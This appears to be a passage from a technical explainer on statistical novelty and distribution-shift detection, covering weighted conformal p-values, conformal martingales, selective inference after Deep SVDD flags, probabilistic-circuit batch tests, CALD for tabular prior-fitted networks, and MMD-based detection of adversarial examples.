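Procedures such as Benjamini–Hochberg control the expected share of flags that are false, without an estimate of $\pi$. But they don't limit how many novel inputs they miss, and with a small calibration set they may flag nothing.

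### When the inliers change

The guarantee also assumes that new inliers are exchangeable with the calibration inliers. Suppose a camera's lens slowly gets dirty, and the scores of ordinary photographs rise by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold set for 5% false alarms then flags 12.6% of inliers. In the example with 100 novel inputs, the number of false flags rises from 495 to about 1,250.

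#### Reweighting the calibration set

Some changes only alter how common each kind of inlier is. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, study a correction for this case. Each calibration inlier gets a weight $w_i$, the ratio of its density among current inliers to its density among calibration inliers. For a new input with weight $w$ and score $S$, the p-value becomes

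$$p = \frac{w + \sum_{i:\,S_i \ge S} w_i}{w + \sum_i w_i}.$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

For example, suppose the calibration set has 900 daytime photographs and 100 taken at night, but half of the inliers in use are taken at night. Each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each night photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose 10 daytime and 30 night calibration photographs score at least as high as a new night photograph. Its ordinary p-value is 41/1,001 ≈ 0.041, so a test at the 5% level flags it. Its weighted p-value is about 0.16, because scores this high are common at night.

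The correction makes p-values coarser. A night photograph that outscores the whole calibration set gets a p-value of 5/1,005 ≈ 0.005, five times the smallest unweighted value. A standard formula for effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

puts the weighted calibration set at about 360 inliers instead of 1,000. If the Benjamini–Hochberg rule screens 1,000 inputs with a target of 0.1, it can't flag any night photograph unless it flags at least 50 inputs in total. Without weights, the minimum is ten. Its proof also no longer applies, because weighting can destroy the positive dependence between p-values, so a guarantee requires a procedure designed for weighted p-values.

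Randomisation can remove the lower limit on the p-value by multiplying the new input's own weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. The p-value of the most extreme night photograph is then uniform between 0 and 0.005. With a cut-off of 0.001, the test flags that photograph only one time in five, however strange it is. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the weighted calibration scores. In their experiments, this found anomalies where unrandomised p-values found none, and error rates stayed under control, but the smoothed p-values are valid only in the limit of large samples.

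No version of reweighting works for conditions missing from the calibration set. If the set contains no photographs of snow, reweighting can't be used to estimate how inliers score in snow. The method also assumes that night photographs haven't changed, so it can't correct for the dirty lens.

The weights usually have to be estimated. Hennhöfer and Preisach estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. Novel inputs make the two sets easier to distinguish, so the classifier may give a novel input a large weight, which raises the smallest p-value that input can get. They limit the most extreme weights, but the builder still has to decide which differences to correct for and which to detect.

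#### Knowing when to recalibrate

When the data drifts gradually, one can give recent calibration scores more weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes guarantees for this approach that weaken as the drift grows, though they apply to prediction sets rather than novelty tests. Collecting new inliers and recalibrating is a more general remedy, but someone must confirm that the new inputs are inliers.

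A stream of p-values can show when this is necessary. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product called a conformal martingale, one version of which is

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the product by 2.24, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If p-values are uniform and independent, each factor averages 1, so the product does not tend to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the stream is. Six p-values of 0.05 in a row would take it from 1 to 125.

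That bound requires each factor to average at most 1 given all the earlier p-values. A single fixed calibration set doesn't ensure this, because an unlucky set makes every later p-value too small. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore treat their demonstration with a fixed set as illustrative.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the inliers have drifted or novel inputs have become common. Recalibrating on recent inputs is right in the first case, but in the second it would make the test accept the novel inputs.

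### Testing an input because it looked strange

People often compute a p-value only after a detector has flagged an input, to check whether the flag is significant. This can make the false alarm rate meaningless. Suppose inliers' scores follow $N(0,1)$ and a detector flags every score above 1.645. The ordinary one-sided p-value computed from the same score is below 0.05 for every flagged inlier, so every false alarm passes the check.

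A valid check compares the input only with other inliers that the detector would have flagged. These flagged inliers make up 5% of all inliers, so the corrected p-value is the ordinary one divided by 0.05. A score of 2 has an ordinary p-value of 0.023 and a corrected one of 0.46. A corrected p-value of 0.05 requires a score of 2.81.

Cao, Dang and Vo (2026), in *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*, derive such a correction for a neural detector. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data close to a fixed centre, and flags an input if the network maps it too far away. Their method, PADI, then tests the flagged input with a different statistic, the sum of its absolute differences from the average of $m$ reference inliers:

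$$T = \sum_{u} \lvert x_u - \bar{x}_u \rvert.$$

The input's coordinates are $x_u$, and the corresponding averages are $\bar{x}_u$. An inlier far from the centre in the network's features also tends to be far from $\bar{x}_u$, so ignoring the selection still makes p-values too small.

PADI assumes that every inlier is the same underlying signal plus Gaussian noise with a known covariance matrix. It computes the corrected p-value as follows:

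1. It holds fixed the sign of each difference $x_u - \bar{x}_u$. Within this restriction, $T$ is a weighted sum of the data, and without the restrictions it would have a Gaussian distribution.
2. It holds fixed the part of the data that is independent of this weighted sum. The data can then vary only along one line, and the position on the line determines $T$.
3. It finds the stretches of the line on which the signs stay the same and the network still flags the input. The network is linear on each of a finite number of pieces, so the squared distance from the centre is a quadratic function on each piece, and solving it gives the ends of the stretches.
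4. It restricts the Gaussian distribution of $T$ to those stretches and computes the probability of a value at least as large as the observed one.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, five tabular datasets, and small patches of photographs showing carpet, grid, tile, wood and zippers. At level 0.05, the uncorrected test's false positive rate was far above 5% in all of them, while PADI's stayed close to 5%. Leaving out either the signs or the detector's decision in step 3 also produced too many false positives on the simulated data. A simpler version that keeps the data within a single linear piece of the network also controlled the false positive rate, but detected fewer anomalies.

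The 5% here applies to inliers that the detector has already flagged. If the detector flags 5% of inliers and PADI confirms 5% of those, the combined false alarm rate is 0.25%. The combined test is stricter, so it will also miss some novel inputs that the detector flagged.

The assumption of a single signal also makes the null hypothesis much narrower than "the input comes from the training distribution". The assumption may suit patches of a uniform carpet, but photographs of horses and ships don't share an underlying signal. The method's exact calculation also doesn't cover networks that aren't piecewise linear, such as standard vision transformers. Cao and colleagues warn that even a valid selective p-value is not the probability that the input is an anomaly, and that it measures differences in the raw input rather than in meaning.

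When a detector screens many inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often a simpler way to account for picking out the smallest p-values. It does this by using the p-values of all the inputs, including the unremarkable ones. It is a mistake to discard the unflagged inputs and treat the remaining p-values as if they had not been selected.

### One input or a batch

Averaging scores over a batch, as the typicality test does, makes small shifts easier to detect. If novelty raises the average score by 0.2 standard deviations, a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the shift from one input 7% of the time. The average of 200 scores varies $1/\sqrt{200}$ as much as a single score, so the same shift is 2.83 standard deviations of the average, and the test detects it 88% of the time.

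This calculation assumes that all 200 inputs are novel. If only 20 are, the average shifts by 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the power falls to about 9%.

#### A batch test without held-out data

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) develops a batch test based on probabilistic circuits. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables by repeatedly multiplying and mixing simpler distributions. Each node is a distribution over some of the variables, and one can compute its probabilities exactly.

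The test evaluates an input at many nodes and collects the resulting likelihoods in a vector $L(x)$. It averages these vectors over a batch of $n$ inputs and measures the distance from the average that the circuit predicts:

$$D = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{P}[L(X)] \Big\rVert.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution that the circuit has learned. The circuit also provides the exact covariance matrix of $L(X)$. Bhumika K and colleagues use this matrix to derive an approximate threshold for $D$, so the test needs no calibration set.

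They trained circuits on one class at a time from five tabular datasets and used the other classes as novel inputs. The table shows results at level 0.05, averaged over the datasets. It also includes false alarms for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard test that compares the averages of many functions over two samples.

| Inputs in batch | Power, circuit test | False alarms on real inliers, circuit test | False alarms on real inliers, MMD |
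|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.086 | 0.166 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.807 |

The circuit test was hardly more likely to flag a single novel input than a single inlier, but with batches of 100 it detected nearly every shift. The novel batches contained only novel inputs, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the test detects a few novel inputs among many inliers.

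The false alarm rate on real inliers rose with batch size because the circuit only approximates their distribution. On batches generated by the circuit itself, the rate stayed between about 6% and 7%. Larger batches make both novelty and the circuit's errors easier to detect. If a model misjudges the average score of inliers by 0.05 standard deviations, a one-sided test at the 5% level flags 5.5% of single inliers but 47% of batches of 1,000.

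The problem was worse with more complex data. The circuit test flagged 17.8% of batches of 1,000 inliers when handwritten digits were shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and 82.3% at the full resolution of 28 by 28 pixels.

MMD's false alarm rate of 80.7% has the same cause. Bhumika K and colleagues assumed that no real inliers would be available after training, so they used samples from the circuit as MMD's reference data. Comparing inputs with held-out inliers, as conformal tests do, would have avoided the circuit's errors.

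#### What a batch verdict leaves open

The null hypothesis of a batch test is that the whole batch was drawn from the training distribution. Rejecting it doesn't show whether every input is slightly unusual, a few are extremely unusual, or ordinary inputs appear in the wrong proportions. For example, a batch of 100 ordinary horse photographs is very unlikely to have been drawn from a training distribution with ten equally common classes, even if none of the photographs is novel.

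The circuit test can identify the variables that contribute most to the distance. In one example, it compared a batch of handwritten eights with zeros and highlighted the centre of the image, where an eight has strokes that a zero lacks. Bhumika K and colleagues present these results as clues to where the shift lies, not as explanations of its cause. The results show which part of the input has changed across the batch, but not which inputs are responsible.

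### Novel but harmless

Correctly detecting a novel input may not matter to the user if the model still gives the right answers. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues designed CALD, a batch test meant to detect only shifts that reduce a model's accuracy (*When to Trust a PFN*, 2026). They developed it for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are pretrained models for tables that take labelled rows as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without further training.

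CALD keeps a small anchor set of labelled inliers. When an unlabelled batch arrives, it briefly trains the last part of the network to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting the network's original predictions on the new batch. If the batch resembles the anchor set, these goals conflict, and the error on the anchor set stays high. If the batch differs from the anchor set, the network can change its predictions on the batch without affecting those on the anchor set, so the anchor error falls further.

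The test repeats this procedure on $K$ batches of known inliers and flags a new batch if its final anchor error is lower than nearly all of theirs. The false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, which is about 7% for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 50$.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with batches of 128 inputs. They classed a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. The table shows the share of batches flagged, averaged over the seven datasets in each group. It includes CALD with two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL, and four existing scores. One of these scores, GradOrth, is based on the network's gradients.

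| Test | Harmful shifts flagged | Benign shifts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Low confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65% | 39% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 36% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

On the Adult dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet MMD flagged every batch, while CALD flagged none. But CALD flagged at least 92% of batches with either network on a dataset of diabetes patients, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

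Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no existing score matches CALD at detecting harmful shifts while ignoring benign ones. The averages for TabICL support this, though CALD's advantage over simply using low confidence as the score is modest. But with TabPFN, GradOrth detected about as many harmful shifts as CALD and raised fewer alarms on benign ones. The comparison somewhat favours CALD, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate using data that included known shifts. The false alarm guarantee doesn't cover that choice, but they report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

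Part of the difficulty is deciding which shifts count as harmful and which as benign. CALD flagged at least 98% of batches from a bank marketing dataset that counts as benign because accuracy fell by 4.4 points, whereas a fall of 4.8 would have counted as harmful. Many users would want to know about a 4.4-point drop.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no test based only on features can track harm perfectly. Suppose a model is wrong exactly on the inputs in a region that contains 10% of inliers. If a shift rearranges the other 90% of inputs without moving any into the region, accuracy stays at 90%, however different the inputs look. If it moves another 10% of inputs into the region, accuracy falls to 80%, although most inputs haven't changed. Without information about where the model is wrong, a test can't reliably distinguish these shifts.

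Their theorem that anchor error is lower on harmful batches applies only to extreme shifts. The theorem's condition failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it, but direct measurements supported the proposed mechanism on nine of them.

Calibration can't prevent alarms on benign shifts. It limits how often the test flags batches from the original distribution, but a benign shift produces batches from a different one. When CALD flags such a batch, it correctly rejects its null hypothesis, even if the user considers the alarm false.

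### Inputs that someone chose

The calculations so far treat novel inputs as draws from some fixed distribution, but people can also design inputs to cause errors. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) uses MMD to test whether inputs altered to fool a classifier come from a different distribution than ordinary ones. The data were handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements.

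In most cases, a batch of 50 altered inputs was enough for the test to reject the null hypothesis in all 200 repetitions. It accepted about 95% of ordinary batches, as intended at level 0.05. One kind of altered digit required batches of 100, and another went undetected even in batches of 500.

The test could not identify individual altered inputs, so Grosse and colleagues also trained classifiers with an extra class for them. The classifiers caught more than 80% of altered inputs on two of the three datasets, but they note in the paper that later work had found this approach vulnerable.

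A guarantee about randomly drawn inliers does not protect against an adversary who knows the test, because every test misses some kinds of outliers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore list adversarial inputs among the cases that CALD does not cover.
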